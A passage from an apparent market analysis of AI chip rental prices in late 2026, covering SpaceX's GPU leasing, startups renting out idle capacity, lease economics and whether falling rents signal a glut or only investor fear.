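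Musk replied that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, so SpaceX's average rental price was going up (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk has chips to rent out, but his account is compatible with SemiAnalysis's. Training a large model requires thousands of chips with fast links between them, so a collection of small clusters can't replace a large one.

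Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them for rent from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% less than the market rate in late November. Anthropic is probably moving to newer chips, since its revenue is still growing fast. The cluster draws perhaps 70 megawatts, about 2% of the capacity that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have by the end of 2026.

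The offer still affects the resale value of older chips. A used chip is worth roughly what it can still earn, less the cost of running it. An H200 rented out all year brings in about $57,000 at $6.53 an hour and $44,000 at $5. A lender that had financed H200s would have to value them lower at the new rate, even if every one were rented out.

### Spare capacity that rents don't show

Some AI startups are renting out leased computing they don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes one well-known startup that is doing this despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month. Startups signed long leases to be sure of getting chips, and they keep paying for the servers when they sit idle between training runs. The excess is returning to the market as the shortage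 eases, which is consistent with the theory of padded orders. Brokers expect more startups to do the same, but the resale market is still small.

Chips that nobody has installed don't affect rents. In October, Amazon had about $5 billion of new Nvidia servers in warehouses because its data centres lacked power, according to *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026). That equals nearly 5% of Nvidia's latest quarterly data centre revenue. If more buyers ran out of power, unused chips could pile up while rents for installed ones stayed high.

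Long leases give an idea of where customers and landlords expect rents to go. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what builders earn a year from each megawatt. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months paid about $40 million, while five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Rents starting at $40 million would have to fall by about 39% a year to average $18.7 million over five years. The expected fall is probably smaller, because landlords also accept less in return for a guaranteed tenant and some of the five-year contracts date from before the shortage.

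Export rules may also have pushed rents down. The United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, argues that this could free up computing capacity for American AI companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. All three rents in the table had peaked by then, so the rule can't have started the decline unless Chinese customers gave up their leases before it took effect.

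### Fear or a surplus?

If investors were merely nervous, share prices would fall while memory prices and chip rental rates held steady. A glut would eventually lower all three. A power shortage, by contrast, can leave new chips unsold without lowering rental rates for those already running.

| Situation | Shares | DRAM prices | Rents for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' fear alone | Fall | Hold or rise | Hold or rise |
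| General glut of AI chips | Fall | Fall, spot prices first | Fall for most chips, cluster sizes and lease lengths |
| Chips waiting for power | May fall | Weaken if buyers postpone orders | Hold or rise |
| Late November 2026 | Down about 30% | Still rising, but more slowly | 9% to 24% below their highs, then mixed |

In mid-November, fear alone could explain the slump in Nvidia's shares, since the company was reporting higher rental rates. That explanation was harder to maintain by the end of the month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks, and Faisal reports that prices for multi-year leases were slipping too.

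Rents are still far too high to indicate a glut, which requires prices too low to cover costs. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building a megawatt, spread over five years, at between $8.6 million and $11.4 million a year. If rents on CoreWeave's short contracts fell 24%, as the B300's did, they would still bring in about $30 million per megawatt a year. Electricity, staff and interest add to the building cost, but the margin is large. Owners who rent out chips on cheap five-year contracts have a much smaller margin, although their rents are fixed.

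Rental rates fell during 2025, but no glut followed, and chips were almost impossible to find a few months later. Small providers led the cuts that year. In November 2026, one of the largest providers was among those cutting rates, and it plans to bring many more chips into service in 2027.
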